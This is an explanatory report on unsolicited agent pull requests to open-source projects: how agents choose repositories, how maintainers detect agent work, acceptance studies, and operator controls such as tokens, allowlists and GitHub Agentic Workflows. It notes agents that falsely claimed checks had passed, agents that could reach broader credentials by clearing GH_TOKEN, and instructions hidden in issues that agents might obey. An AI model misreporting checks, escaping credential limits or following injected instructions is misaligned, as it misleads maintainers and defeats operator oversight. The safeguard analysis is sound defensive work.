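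Operators have practical reasons to restrict an agent to certain languages, since a model may write some languages better than others and the agent needs the right tools to run the code. The settings in the table are evidence that operators do this, but they don't show which language agents choose most often. A raw count of pull requests wouldn't show this either, because common languages have more repositories to choose from. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) compares languages and finds more variation among newer projects than older ones. But it measures how much projects use agents for their own work, which may have little to do with how often strangers' agents send them pull requests.

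### Size of the backlog

Bob reasons that a repository with 50 open issues probably has something it can work on, while one with three may not. dogood divides the number of open issues by the number of contributors to estimate which projects need help most. The satire's advice to keep "roughly 15 open issues per contributor" is close to this measure, which a real agent uses.

A project with a large backlog would receive more pull requests even if agents ignored the backlog's size. An agent that picks open issues at random is ten times as likely to pick one from a project with 500 of them as from one with 50. But a large backlog can count against a project. For example, zk0x's scam filter treats more than 50 open issues as a warning sign.

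All of this comes from designs and from Bob's account. The closest evidence to direct observation is from iD, where unsolicited work now seems to follow the list of recently updated issues, including reports the maintainers never assessed. If that holds elsewhere, closing old issues would do little to keep agents away.

### Tests, types and instruction files

Tests let an agent check its work before submitting it. Type annotations, which state what kind of data each part of a program expects, expose some mistakes even earlier. Bob reports that its best pull requests come from projects with strict automatic checks, but none of the three designs in the table lists tests or types as a reason to select a project. Missing tests may attract agents more directly because they create tasks. Folio's bot came to write tests, and zk0x (2026) reports in *I Sent 240 PRs to Open Source Repos Using an AI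 Agent* that maintainers merged about 20 of roughly 30 pull requests that added tests.

Bob gives more weight to a responsive maintainer, which it calls the biggest factor in whether it keeps contributing. zk0x reached a similar conclusion after a week of unattended submissions to more than 30 repositories, eight of which accounted for all 72 merges. The post advises returning to projects that have already merged something. If the post is right, merging an agent's first pull request makes a second more likely. But the post is not very reliable, since it lists one repository as having merged five pull requests and later as having merged none.

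Bob treats an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file as a sign that a project welcomes agents. But Bob's software loads these files after it has started working in a repository, so they can't have led it there. An agent could search GitHub for the files, but none of the three designs mentions doing so.

If repositories with instruction files do receive more agent pull requests, the files might not be the cause. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 27.9% of projects with instruction files were about AI, against 13.3% of similar projects without them. Among the projects with files, the more popular ones were more likely to include rules on pull requests or AI contributions. The projects' own developers may use agents heavily, and outside agents may be drawn by the projects' subject or popularity.

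Documents written for people affect how dogood scores a project. Suppose each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, and the date library scores 0 for social impact, 0.6 for need, 0.5 for popularity and 1 for its documents. Its total is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.50. If the maintainer deleted the contributing guide, the code of conduct and the issue templates, the total would halve to 0.25, making the project less attractive to the agent but also less helpful to human newcomers.

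### Issues that already describe a fix

An issue that identifies the faulty line and proposes a correction leaves the model little to work out. Some developers suspect that agents take up any such issue that nobody fixes at once. By its own account, Bob completes issues fastest when they have a clear description, the expected behaviour and ideally a test, which partly supports this suspicion. tom likewise found that well-specified issues attract the most competition.

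It is hard to tell from the observed cases whether a clear description attracts agents, because well-described issues often have other features that could attract them. MJ Rathbun's pull request to Matplotlib answered an issue that described a small performance improvement, but Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, notes that the issue also had the "good first issue" label. Maintainers tend to both label and carefully explain the tasks they prepare for beginners. Neil reports that many issues now arrive with an AI-generated analysis, so issues with a ready-made diagnosis are probably becoming more common.

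### Why existing datasets cannot settle the question

AIDev, the largest public collection of agents' pull requests, contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, but Li and colleagues provide detailed records only for repositories with more than 100 stars. Those records cover 3.6% of the total, the same 33,596 pull requests that Xu and colleagues checked for overlaps. An earlier release set the limit at 500 stars, which *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports cut 456,535 pull requests to 7,122. These limits exclude many hobby projects like Folio, so the detailed records can't show whether agents treat small projects differently. Research on newcomer labels can have the same gap. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026), for example, covers only popular projects.

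The collection also mostly reflects people's choices about where to use agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) calls the developer who starts each agent its "launcher". A project may have many Copilot pull requests because its maintainers like assigning issues to Copilot.

A few projects can also dominate the totals. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew a pool of 19,403 pull requests from AIDev's detailed records, and 39.3% of them came from one repository, mochilang/mochi. A ranking of languages based on that pool would largely reflect that one project.

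More data of the same kind would not show which features attract agents, because AIDev records what agents submitted but not what they passed over. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 agent pull requests answer issues with a newcomer label and 700 answer issues without one. If agents had 1,000 labelled and 9,000 unlabelled issues to choose from, they submitted 30 pull requests per 100 labelled issues and about 8 per 100 unlabelled ones, so the rate for labelled issues was almost four times as high. If they submitted the same pull requests with 5,000 issues of each kind to choose from, the rates were 6 and 14 per 100, so the rate for labelled issues was less than half the rate for unlabelled ones.

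Even a full list of the available issues would not separate the effects of these features, because they can occur together. *Bug bounty* (2026), the trap issue meant to get a crab emoji from agents, had a promised reward, exact instructions and more than a dozen labels, in a project with over 136,000 stars. Any of these could have attracted an agent that responded.

### A test with randomly assigned labels

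An experiment could separate the effect of a label from the effects of other features. Maintainers of many projects, large and small, would choose pairs of real issues of similar difficulty and description length, then toss a coin to decide which issue in each pair gets the label "good first issue". Both issues in a pair would belong to the same project, so they would share its stars, language and files. If the labelled issues received more agent pull requests across many pairs, the label would be the likely cause.

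The other issue in each pair should get a neutral label, such as "confirmed", at the same moment. Adding a label can move an issue up the list of recently updated ones, and without the neutral label the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the label's meaning from the effect of the update. Some pairs could instead compare "good first issue" with a phrase like iD's "new contributor opportunity", to test whether agents respond to the exact words. The researchers would need to choose that phrase carefully, because the list of label synonyms that GitHub used in 2020 had about 300 names. GitHub was also using machine learning to find easy issues, so an unlabelled issue may still appear among its recommendations, which would make the label's effect look smaller.

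The main result would be the share of issues that receive a pull request from an unattended agent within a week, and the time until the first one. The total number of pull requests is a poorer measure because some agents skip an issue once a competitor has submitted. Because the label is also meant to attract human newcomers, someone who cannot see which issue had the label would have to judge which submissions came from agents.

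An agent that arrives for the labelled issue in a pair may also go on to the unlabelled one, much as Archestra's bots spread through its repository. This would shrink the difference between the two issues. To detect this, the researchers could randomly choose which projects use the label, then compare whole projects.

The number of issues needed depends on the size of the effect. If agents answer 5% of unlabelled issues and 15% of labelled ones, about 140 issues in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the label raises the share only from 5% to 7%, each group needs about 2,200. These figures assume the issues are independent, so more would be needed if a few agents each visited many of them.

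Researchers could test bounties in the same way, with real money, and add instruction files to randomly chosen projects that agree. They can't randomly assign a programming language to an existing project, and stars would be difficult to assign honestly. For those two features, they would do better to collect agents' search settings, or to record every issue a search returned and the one the agent chose.

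## How to tell which submissions come from agents, and how they fare

An experiment with labels would need someone to judge which pull requests came from agents, as maintainers must whenever a stranger submits one. GitHub shows which account opened a pull request but not what wrote the code. Maintainers and researchers therefore look for traces that agents leave, or ask agents to identify themselves. Both approaches detect that an agent was used but don't show whether anyone checked its work. The traces can be the same whether the person submitting the code read every line or none.

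| What to look for | Wrongly suggests an unattended agent when | Misses an agent when |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own account | A maintainer started the agent and is waiting for its work | The agent uses an ordinary account |
| A signature in the commits or description | A person checked or rewrote the code and left the signature in | The operator has switched signatures off |
| A branch name such as "cursor/fix" | A person is repairing a database cursor | The operator has chosen another name |
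| Speed | A developer wrote the fix before opening the issue | The agent waits before submitting |
| Volume | One person makes the same small correction in many projects | The operator spreads the work over several accounts |
| Writing style | A person writes long, neatly structured descriptions | The operator tells the agent to write plainly |
| An answer to a request for disclosure | A person wants the benefit that the request promises | The agent never reads the request, or ignores it |

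### Accounts, signatures and branch names

Some agents have accounts of their own. Cognition's Devin opens pull requests as "devin-ai-integration[bot]", and Google's Jules uses "google-labs-jules[bot]". An ordinary GitHub username can't contain square brackets, so a name with them reliably identifies a registered program. But the agent Kai Gritun used an account that passed for a person's.

Claude Code normally works under the developer's account, but by default it signs its commits (the saved changes that make up a pull request) with the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Users can turn this off, and Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that forbid agents to sign commits. In more than 40% of the projects where they found traces of agents, none of those traces were in the commits, though some of these projects may have set up an agent and never used it. A signature may also name only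 one of several agents involved. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, found Claude Code's signature on 11 pull requests from another agent, Cursor.

Branch names created by Codex, Copilot and Cursor usually start with the agent's name, as in "codex/" or "copilot/". In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) compiled branch names, accounts and signatures for about a dozen agents so that they could exclude agents' work from a sample of human pull requests. They note that nobody clearly knows which agents are active on GitHub. Robbes and colleagues had counted about three dozen by late 2025, but any such list would miss agents that hobbyists had only just built.

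An AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file suggests that the project's own developers use agents, but it doesn't show who wrote a particular pull request.

### Speed and volume

An agent can submit a change sooner than a person could plausibly have written it. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Copilot finished half its pull requests within 13 minutes. Several hundred lines of new code submitted a few minutes after an issue appears strongly suggest an agent, as they did to Folio's developer.

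The volume of submissions is easy to check because GitHub displays an account's public activity. The same paper describes a developer who submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after submitting 176 without one in three years. Such a jump shows that an agent is probably at work, but not that its work goes unreviewed. The Perl developer with 575 agent pull requests, for example, had reviewed them himself.

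The day of the week is a poor clue to whether a pull request came from an agent. According to Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks pull requests with agents' marks on public GitHub, weekend volume is only 2.3% below weekday volume. Copilot's volume falls by 22% at weekends, presumably because many people use it at work. Volunteers also often work on open source at weekends, so a pull request that arrives on a Sunday could come from a volunteer or an agent.

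### Writing style

Agents that leave no signature may still have recognisable habits. Ghaleb trained a model to tell agents' pull requests from people's after removing the lines in which agents name themselves. On a sample with equal numbers of pull requests from agents and people, the model reached an F1 score of 0.85 using only the title and description (the score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It scored 0.89 when it also had the commit messages, the code and details such as the number of files. With the code alone it scored 0.65, so agents seem easier to recognise from how they describe a change than from the change itself.

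A maintainer can spot some of these habits without a model. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code's commit messages had a median length of 231 characters, not counting its signature, compared with 58 for the agent with the next-longest messages. Codex kept its titles, descriptions and commit messages short.

A detector that scores 0.85 could still give maintainers many false flags. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests, 21 of them from agents, which is the share of sampled public pull requests that carried agents' marks in Amplifying's data up to 31 October 2026. A detector that is right 85% of the time for each group would flag about 18 of the agents' pull requests and 12 of the people's. Two in five flags would be wrong, and some of the people wrongly flagged would be newcomers.

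The score also fell to 0.81 when Ghaleb tested the title-and-description model on repositories it hadn't seen in training. His agent data end in July 2025, and newer models may write differently. He points out that an operator could also evade detection by telling the agent, in a file such as CLAUDE.md, to write in a plain, human-like style. For unfamiliar agents, he recommends using the results to choose which submissions to review rather than to determine who wrote them.

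### The robot-emoji test

A project can also ask contributors to disclose their use of AI, as the game engine Godot does. Honest contributors will answer, but an unattended agent will do so only if it reads the request and acts on it.

In March 2026 the maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers gave automated agents a reason to identify themselves. The repository is a popular list of programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* reports that submissions had grown from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more, with descriptions that felt mechanical. After a joking suggestion on the project's Discord, the maintainer added a note to CONTRIBUTING.md telling agents they could have their pull requests fast-tracked by adding three robot emojis to the end of the title.

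Within 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests (52.5%) had the emojis. The maintainer guessed that another 8 were automated but had not followed the note, which would bring the total to 29 of 40 (72.5%). If that guess is right, the note identified 21 of the 29 automated pull requests (72%). Nobody confirmed the guess, though, and a few people may have added the emojis to get a faster merge.

The test is weak evidence of how common agents are in open source as a whole. A place on a popular list is free publicity, which gives operators with something to promote a reason to send agents there that they don't have for a library with a leap-year bug. The maintainer concluded that many of the submissions came from agents told to submit projects to such lists. Adding an entry to a list also takes far less work than fixing code. This list covers tools for AI models, and the developers of such tools are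 probably more likely than most to use agents. The maintainer sees the same problem in other projects but describes it as more pronounced in this one.

It does show that many agents will identify themselves if a note asks them to. Some also replied to comments and followed complicated instructions, and at least one signed up for an outside service and configured a software build to pass a required check. Others claimed that checks had passed when they hadn't. The maintainer now identifies the pull requests that people wrote by their lack of emojis and deals with those first. This may work less well as the trick becomes known, since an operator can tell an agent to ignore the note.

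### How AIDev finds agents' pull requests

AIDev, the source of much of the research on agents' pull requests, relies on voluntary traces. Li and colleagues collected the work of five products by searching GitHub:

| Agent | How AIDev identifies it | Earliest pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | Its bot account | 24 December 2024 |
| Copilot | Branch name starting "copilot/", plus the account name | 1 January 2025 |
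| Cursor | Branch name starting "cursor/" | 1 January 2025 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 |
| Codex | Branch name starting "codex/" | 16 May 2025 |

The collection ends on 1 August 2025 and holds 932,791 pull requests by 72,189 developers. It leaves out agents other than these five products, such as the home-made bot that visited Folio. It also misses pull requests made using Claude Code with the signature switched off, because nothing in them matches the search.

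Some undetected agent work is counted as human in comparisons. AIDev includes a sample of 6,618 pull requests presumed to be written by people, and Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI in 334 of them (5.0%). That is a minimum, since it counts only those that disclosed AI use in some way. His model, which was not given those signs, classified 10.5% of the sample as more likely to be an agent's work than a person's. He treats that figure as an upper bound because the model was trained on the same imperfect labels.

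Most agent pull requests are in repositories less popular than the ones AIDev records in detail. In a wider sample that Popescu and colleagues drew from June to August 2025, 75.3% of Codex's pull requests and 51.7% of Claude Code's were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of people's. Many of these repositories are probably developers' own small projects.

The mix of agents has changed as well. Codex made most of the pull requests in AIDev's detailed records and Claude Code made only 1.4%, so an average across AIDev mostly describes Codex in the summer of 2025. On 31 October 2026, 19.8% of all public pull requests carried a Claude mark, according to Amplifying.

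### Acceptance and reverts by agent

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) gives more recent acceptance figures, from Python projects with at least 100 stars. It counts pull requests that maintainers had merged or closed, from each agent's release until 20 November 2025. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers December 2024 to July 2025 and also reports how often projects reverted (undid) a merged change. The acceptance percentages in the table are calculated from the counts in the two papers.

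| Author | Merged, as a share of closed pull requests, to November 2025 | Merged, as a share of all pull requests, to July 2025 | Reverted within 90 days of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 90.0% (5,451 of 6,057) | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 75.8% (166 of 219) | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Copilot | 69.4% (874 of 1,259) | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 53.8% (291 of 541) | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 37.8% (512 of 1,355) | 53.8% | 14.5% |
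| People | – | 76.4% | 11.5% |

The two acceptance columns can't be used to measure change over time, because Kraishan's totals include pull requests that were still open, which lowers the rates, and his projects use many languages. Copilot's rise from 43.0% to 69.4% may reflect these differences more than better code.

The columns also don't rank the agents by quality. Codex users tended to refine a change in private and open the pull request when they were satisfied, while Copilot opened an unfinished draft and worked on it in public. On 20 October 2025, according to Robbes and colleagues, the merge rate was 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot. Excluding drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%. People also give different agents different work, and Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* that no agent was the best at every type of task.

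A high acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that maintainers looked closely at the submissions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged over half of agents' pull requests without review early in its study period, but only about 12% by February 2026.

Only two agents had revert rates that differed from people's by more than chance would explain. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. To find reverts, Kraishan took the file that each pull request had altered most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for mentions of a revert. This method misses code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert. It may also count reverts of other changes to the same file, which could help explain why even the human rate is above 11%. The figures also leave out pull requests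 that maintainers rejected, since only merged changes can be reverted.

The biggest problem with applying these averages to an unknown agent is that most of the pull requests probably came from people using agents in projects they already worked on. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) in effect limited its sample to such people by excluding developers who had opened no pull requests before January 2025 and those with agent pull requests in more than one repository. Either rule would exclude Kai Gritun. Maintainers had merged 6,819 (72.3%) of the 9,427 closed pull requests that remained.

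Agents seem to have much lower acceptance rates in repositories that are new to them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) grouped agents' fixes for performance problems by the repository's history with the same agent. Maintainers accepted 37% of fixes if the repository had never received a pull request from that agent, 31% if it had received some but merged none, 51% if it had merged one to four, and 70% if it had merged at least 20. The 37% rate is probably a better estimate for a stranger's agent than any figure in the table, but it is still likely too high, because some of those first pull requests will have come from the project's own developers trying a new tool.

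### The Delft experiment

For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on “Good First Issues” in Open-Source Projects*, Sabău (2026) submitted 90 agent-written pull requests to 45 repositories, two to each, between 18 January and 4 March 2026. The projects, which hadn't asked for the changes, were active, used Python, TypeScript or Java, and had at least 100 stars and a contributing guide. Copilot wrote the code with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

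Every task was labeled "good first issue" and had no linked pull request, so there was no visible competitor. Sabău left out documentation and translation, which agents already handled well. He cites a comparison in which the acceptance rate was 82.1% for documentation and 66.1% for new features.

He divided the pull requests equally among three conditions, defined by the type of repository and whether he disclosed the use of AI. Repositories counted as "agent-friendly" if they contained instruction files or similar settings for coding agents, and as "standard" if they didn't. He disclosed the use of AI to all of the agent-friendly projects and half of the standard ones.

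For each of the 90 pull requests, Sabău approved the agent's commands, had it run tests on the changed code, read the changes, and checked the description before submitting. If he judged that the model had hallucinated, he didn't submit the change. The experiment therefore measures how maintainers respond to agent-written work that a person has already screened. Unattended agents would probably get worse results, because nobody would hold back their failures.

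| Condition | Merged | Went stale | Closed by a maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, AI disclosed | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 6 | 6 |
| Standard, AI not disclosed | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 7 | 6 |
| Agent-friendly, AI disclosed | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 16 | 4 |
| All | 45 of 90 (50.0%) | 29 | 16 |

(The thesis lists eight stale pull requests in the undisclosed group, but its totals leave room for only seven.)

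Maintainers merged one more pull request when Sabău disclosed the AI than when he didn't, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.793). With 30 pull requests in each group, the experiment could have missed a large effect, and the results are compatible with disclosure lowering acceptance by about 22 percentage points or raising it by about 28. Some maintainers in the undisclosed group may also have guessed that AI was involved, since comments on two of those pull requests expressed distrust of AI-generated work. Six pull requests in the standard group, where the AI was disclosed, drew such comments.

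Projects that had prepared for agents had the lowest acceptance rate. Sabău reports that the difference from the disclosed standard group is statistically significant (p = 0.038), but he made three comparisons without adjusting for that, and a standard adjustment would remove the significance. He also treats two pull requests to the same project as independent, which overstates the evidence.

If the difference is real, it might have little to do with attitudes to AI. The agent-friendly projects had received an average of 1,515 pull requests since May 2025, compared with 462 and 549 in the two standard groups. A longer queue could explain why so many of Sabău's pull requests got no answer. He considers the groups comparable because these differences fell just short of significance, but with only 15 projects in each group, that is weak evidence that they are comparable. Instruction files may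 show that a project's developers use agents themselves, but not that they have time to review pull requests from a stranger's agent.

Of the 90 pull requests, 29 (32%) went stale, which Sabău defined as 30 days without activity. They make up 64% of those that maintainers didn't merge. Some may have been merged later, and a lack of response can mean that a maintainer is on holiday or has quietly decided to refuse the change. Other research suggests that maintainers often don't respond. Many of the rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues read had received no real human attention, and a study summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that most rejected ones closed without any comments on the code.

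**Explicit refusals.** Maintainers closed 16 pull requests, nine of them partly because of AI use. In one project, two refusals cited an existing policy against mainly AI-generated work. In another, two cited a ban on AI for good first issues that the project introduced only after Sabău had submitted. In other cases, maintainers wanted evidence of testing, saw too little sign of human review, suspected spam, or preferred a competing pull request that wasn't fully AI-generated. When maintainers commented, they mostly discussed the code's quality and correctness, as they would for any contribution.

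One maintainer asked about design decisions in two undisclosed pull requests. Sabău's procedure passed the questions to the agent, which responded with more commits instead of a written reply. The maintainer couldn't tell whether the contributor understood the problem, and closed both pull requests for that reason, not because of the code.

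## How an operator can limit an agent before it acts

An operator can stop an agent from sending a pull request, while a maintainer can respond only after it arrives. The operator's strongest control is the agent's GitHub token, because GitHub checks it on its own servers regardless of what the model writes. Written instructions are the weakest control because they work only if the model follows them. The controls between these two in strength mostly depend on software that the operator has to set up correctly.

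### What the token permits

A "classic" token, one of two kinds of personal access token GitHub issues, has broad permissions called scopes. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, "public_repo" allows reading and writing code in public repositories, and "repo" adds private ones. An operator can't limit either scope to chosen repositories. An agent using the token never gets more access than the token's owner has, so it can't merge changes into a stranger's project. But opening a pull request normally needs no permission from the project, so an agent with a classic token can submit work to most public projects on GitHub.

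A "fine-grained" token covers the repositories of one user or one organisation. The operator can limit it to specific repositories and set separate permissions for code, issues and pull requests. Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories.

As of September 2026, a fine-grained token can't open a pull request in a public repository unless the token's owner belongs to the project. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists this as a limitation of fine-grained tokens and says that only classic tokens can write to such repositories. The limitation presumably covers issues and comments too, since GitHub describes it as an inability to "contribute". An operator can check by having the agent try to open an issue in a colleague's test repository.

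An agent whose only credential is a fine-grained token for its operator's repositories can therefore read any public project but can't submit anything to it. This limit is useful, but GitHub doesn't intend it as a safeguard. *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) lists it as a missing feature, and GitHub promises to close all such gaps over time. An operator who wants an agent to contribute to other people's projects has to give it a classic token, which can't be limited to named repositories.

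A narrow token also does little to limit an agent that can reach a broader one. Many agents open pull requests with gh, GitHub's command-line program. A normal gh login includes the "repo" scope, which the operator can't remove, according to GitHub's *gh-auth-refresh*. GitHub's *gh auth login* recommends supplying fine-grained tokens through the environment variable GH_TOKEN. But any earlier login stays on the machine, and gh falls back to it if the agent clears the variable. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists other places where an agent with a shell can find credentials, including configuration files, SSH keys and logs.

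A token limited to the operator's repositories can by itself confine an agent to them only if the agent runs somewhere with no other credentials, such as a clean container. Even then, the token doesn't control the number or content of the pull requests the agent opens in those repositories.

### Which tools and commands the agent may use

Operators can also restrict the tools that the harness offers the model. An allowlist might let the agent read issues and search code, but not delete a repository or change branch protection rules. This prevents many accidents, because the harness blocks any tool that isn't on the list.

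A list of allowed tools is much weaker once it includes a shell. An agent without a "create pull request" tool can run `gh` instead, and if the operator blocks `gh`, the agent can send the same request with another program or a short script. To prevent this, the operator would have to predict every command that could publish something.

A firewall that permits only listed websites can stop an agent from sending email or posting on a blog. It can't easily let the agent read GitHub but stop it from posting there, since both kinds of request go to the same addresses. The operator has to set that limit through the permissions on the agent's GitHub token.

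### A list of allowed repositories

With an allowlist, the agent may submit work only to the repositories on the list. This would have kept the self-directed agent MJ Rathbun out of Matplotlib. zk0x's system instead used a blacklist, which allows any project not on it, including those the operator has never heard of.

The strength of an allowlist depends on where the operator puts it. If the list is part of a fine-grained token, GitHub enforces it. If it is in the program that submits the agent's work, it holds as long as the agent can't bypass that program. If it is in the prompt, it is only an instruction, which the agent may not follow.

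Wildcards can make an allowlist broader than the operator intended. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents automatically, the pattern "org/\*" covers every repository in an organisation, which may include ones created later. Setting the target to "\*" lets the agent name any repository, though its token must still allow the write. An allowlist also doesn't protect a project that the operator listed without asking its maintainers.

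### A person's approval before publication

Approval can catch problems that no fixed rule anticipates, such as a correct fix that the project plainly doesn't want. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced one way to allow time for approval, by letting Copilot work on a branch first. Strangers can still find the branch if the repository is public, but the work doesn't join anyone's review queue until the user creates a pull request.

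Copilot's command-line version asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command, according to GitHub's *Application card*. But an operator who has approved 40 test runs in an hour may approve the next command without noticing that it opens a pull request. A separate approval for publishing, which shows the full change and the text that will accompany it, is harder to give by accident.

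Some systems let the agent decide when to ask for approval. In July 2026 GitHub released a public preview of approvals for agents that label, assign or close issues. *GitHub Governance für Agenten in Issues* (2026) presents this as a graded model of risk, in which the agent rates its confidence in each action, the system applies the high-confidence ones immediately, and the rest wait for a person. But if the agent is confident and wrong, no one reviews the action before it takes effect. That may be tolerable for a label, which anyone with the right access can remove, but it is a poor rule for messages to strangers.

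### Caps on submissions and spending

A cap on how many pull requests an agent may submit limits the damage from a mistake that the other controls miss. With a cap of one, an agent that misunderstands its task can annoy one project rather than a hundred. The operator should set the cap well below the platform's own rate limits, which apply to everyone.

The period a limit covers matters as much as the number it sets. An agent limited to three pull requests per run can still open 144 a day if it runs every 30 minutes. A daily cap, or a limit on how many of the agent's pull requests may be open at once, would be closer to what most operators intend.

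Spending caps prevent large bills and stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. They are a poor substitute for a cap on submissions, because a careless pull request costs less to produce than a careful one, so an agent with a small budget can still send many bad ones.

### Written instructions

An operator can also tell the agent what not to do, for example "never open a pull request in a project that bans AI". Such an instruction can express judgements that a token or an allowlist can't, but nothing enforces it. The model may misread it, lose track of it in a long session, or follow a conflicting instruction hidden in an issue.

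More instructions don't necessarily help. Tindle reports that AutoGPT first put AGENTS.md files throughout its repository, but they drew agents' attention to irrelevant material. GitHub reports his view that a bad instruction file is worse than none. Operators should keep instructions for matters of judgement and use the token or the publishing program to block anything the agent must never do.

### The limits on Copilot cloud agent

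GitHub builds several of these controls into Copilot cloud agent, the version of Copilot that works on GitHub's servers. The table combines GitHub's description of its safeguards with GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*.

| Built-in limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Only people with write access can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else | An owner can let outsiders' actions trigger an automation |
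| It can change only the repository chosen at the start of the task | An owner can let it read other repositories |
| It can push to only one branch: a new one beginning "copilot/", or that of a pull request where someone mentions it | On a public repository, anyone can read the branch |
| It can open one pull request per task | A person or an automation can start many tasks |
| It can't mark its draft as ready, approve it or merge it | A person can merge it without reading it |
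| CI workflows wait until someone with write access approves them | An owner can let them start automatically |
| A firewall restricts internet access | An owner can change the firewall or switch it off |
| A session ends after 59 minutes | Nothing: no setting extends it |

Copilot's credentials are unusually restricted. It can't run `git push` itself and can only request simple pushes to its branch, which must also satisfy the project's protection rules. Each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author, and links to the session log, so an administrator can trace an unwanted change to that person.

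By default, Copilot scans its changes for security faults, exposed passwords and dependencies with known problems, then has a second Copilot tool review them. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from issues before the model receives them. This keeps out instructions an attacker has hidden there, but the attacker can still write the same instructions in visible text.

Copilot's cloud agent can read and change files even when an administrator has set "content exclusions" that tell Copilot to ignore them.

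Together these rules prevent Copilot from searching GitHub for issues and moving from one stranger's project to the next, as Folio's bot did, because someone with write access must start each task or set up the automation that does. However, a user has write access to her own fork. She can have Copilot fix the leap-year bug there and then open a pull request in the original library herself, even if she hasn't read the fix.

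### GitHub Agentic Workflows

With GitHub Agentic Workflows, an operator can build an agent for almost any repetitive task, and choose from several companies' models. Its designers assume that the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. They therefore separate the agent, which can only read, from the program that writes to GitHub. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* calls the permitted write actions "safe outputs". An agent that opens a pull request goes through these steps:

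1. The operator describes the task in ordinary language and declares the permitted outputs in a block of settings. A compiler checks the settings and turns the file into a workflow for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.
2. The agent runs in a container with read-only permissions. A firewall restricts its connections, and a separate proxy holds the credential for the model.
3. The agent records its request for a pull request in a file. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
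4. After the agent stops, a second AI agent with no write access examines the request and the code for leaked secrets, malicious changes and policy violations. If it finds any, the workflow ends.
5. Ordinary code checks that the operator declared this type of output and that the request is within the cap. It also cleans the text, for instance by removing links to unapproved websites.
6. A separate job with write permission applies the changes to a new branch and opens the pull request.

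Because of this separation, an agent that obeys a hostile instruction can only add another request to the file. The caps then limit how many requests get through. If the operator permits these actions, the defaults are one new pull request, one new issue and one comment per run.

Other defaults limit the pull requests an agent can open. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that new pull requests are drafts unless the operator changes the setting, which the agent can't override. The system also refuses changes to dependency lists, instruction files such as AGENTS.md, and the folder that holds CI workflows. An attacker could use any of these to run other code or influence later agents.

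The operator can also have GitHub hold the job that writes changes until a named reviewer approves it. A "staged" mode shows what the workflow would do, without doing it. A new operator could run an agent in this mode for a week and count how many of its proposed pull requests were worth sending.

Most of the ways in which this design can fail begin with a setting:

- **No declared outputs.** An operator who omits the list may expect the agent to publish nothing, but the system then lets it create one issue per run. The operator has to switch this off explicitly.
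- **A blocked pull request.** If GitHub refuses to create the pull request, the system opens an issue instead, unless the operator disables that fallback.
- **Automatic merging.** An experimental output can merge pull requests once they pass the configured checks, so using safe outputs doesn't guarantee human review.
- **Writing by another route.** An operator can give the agent direct write permission or add custom jobs, which GitHub treats as separate trust boundaries.

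GitHub's *Security Architecture* also acknowledges that this staged process can't correct a token with too many permissions. By default, the AI check uses the same AI engine as the agent, so one misleading text might fool both. All of this describes GitHub's design and doesn't measure how well the system withstands attack. Still, the fixed caps and the separate write job are more reliable than the AI check because they don't depend on either model's judgement.

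### 575 pull requests to one's own projects

Perl developer Todd Rinaldo used much simpler controls. He ran a bot called koan on 20 repositories that he maintains for CPAN, Perl's public archive of software modules. koan had no permission to merge. In three weeks, Rinaldo reviewed 575 agent-written pull requests and published 58 releases.

Rinaldo's reviewing limited koan's output, and he describes himself as the bottleneck "by design". koan monitors the usage limits of a Claude account and schedules work to use as much of the allowance as possible. Money was hardly a constraint, since a $100 monthly subscription was enough, or about 17 cents per merged pull request.

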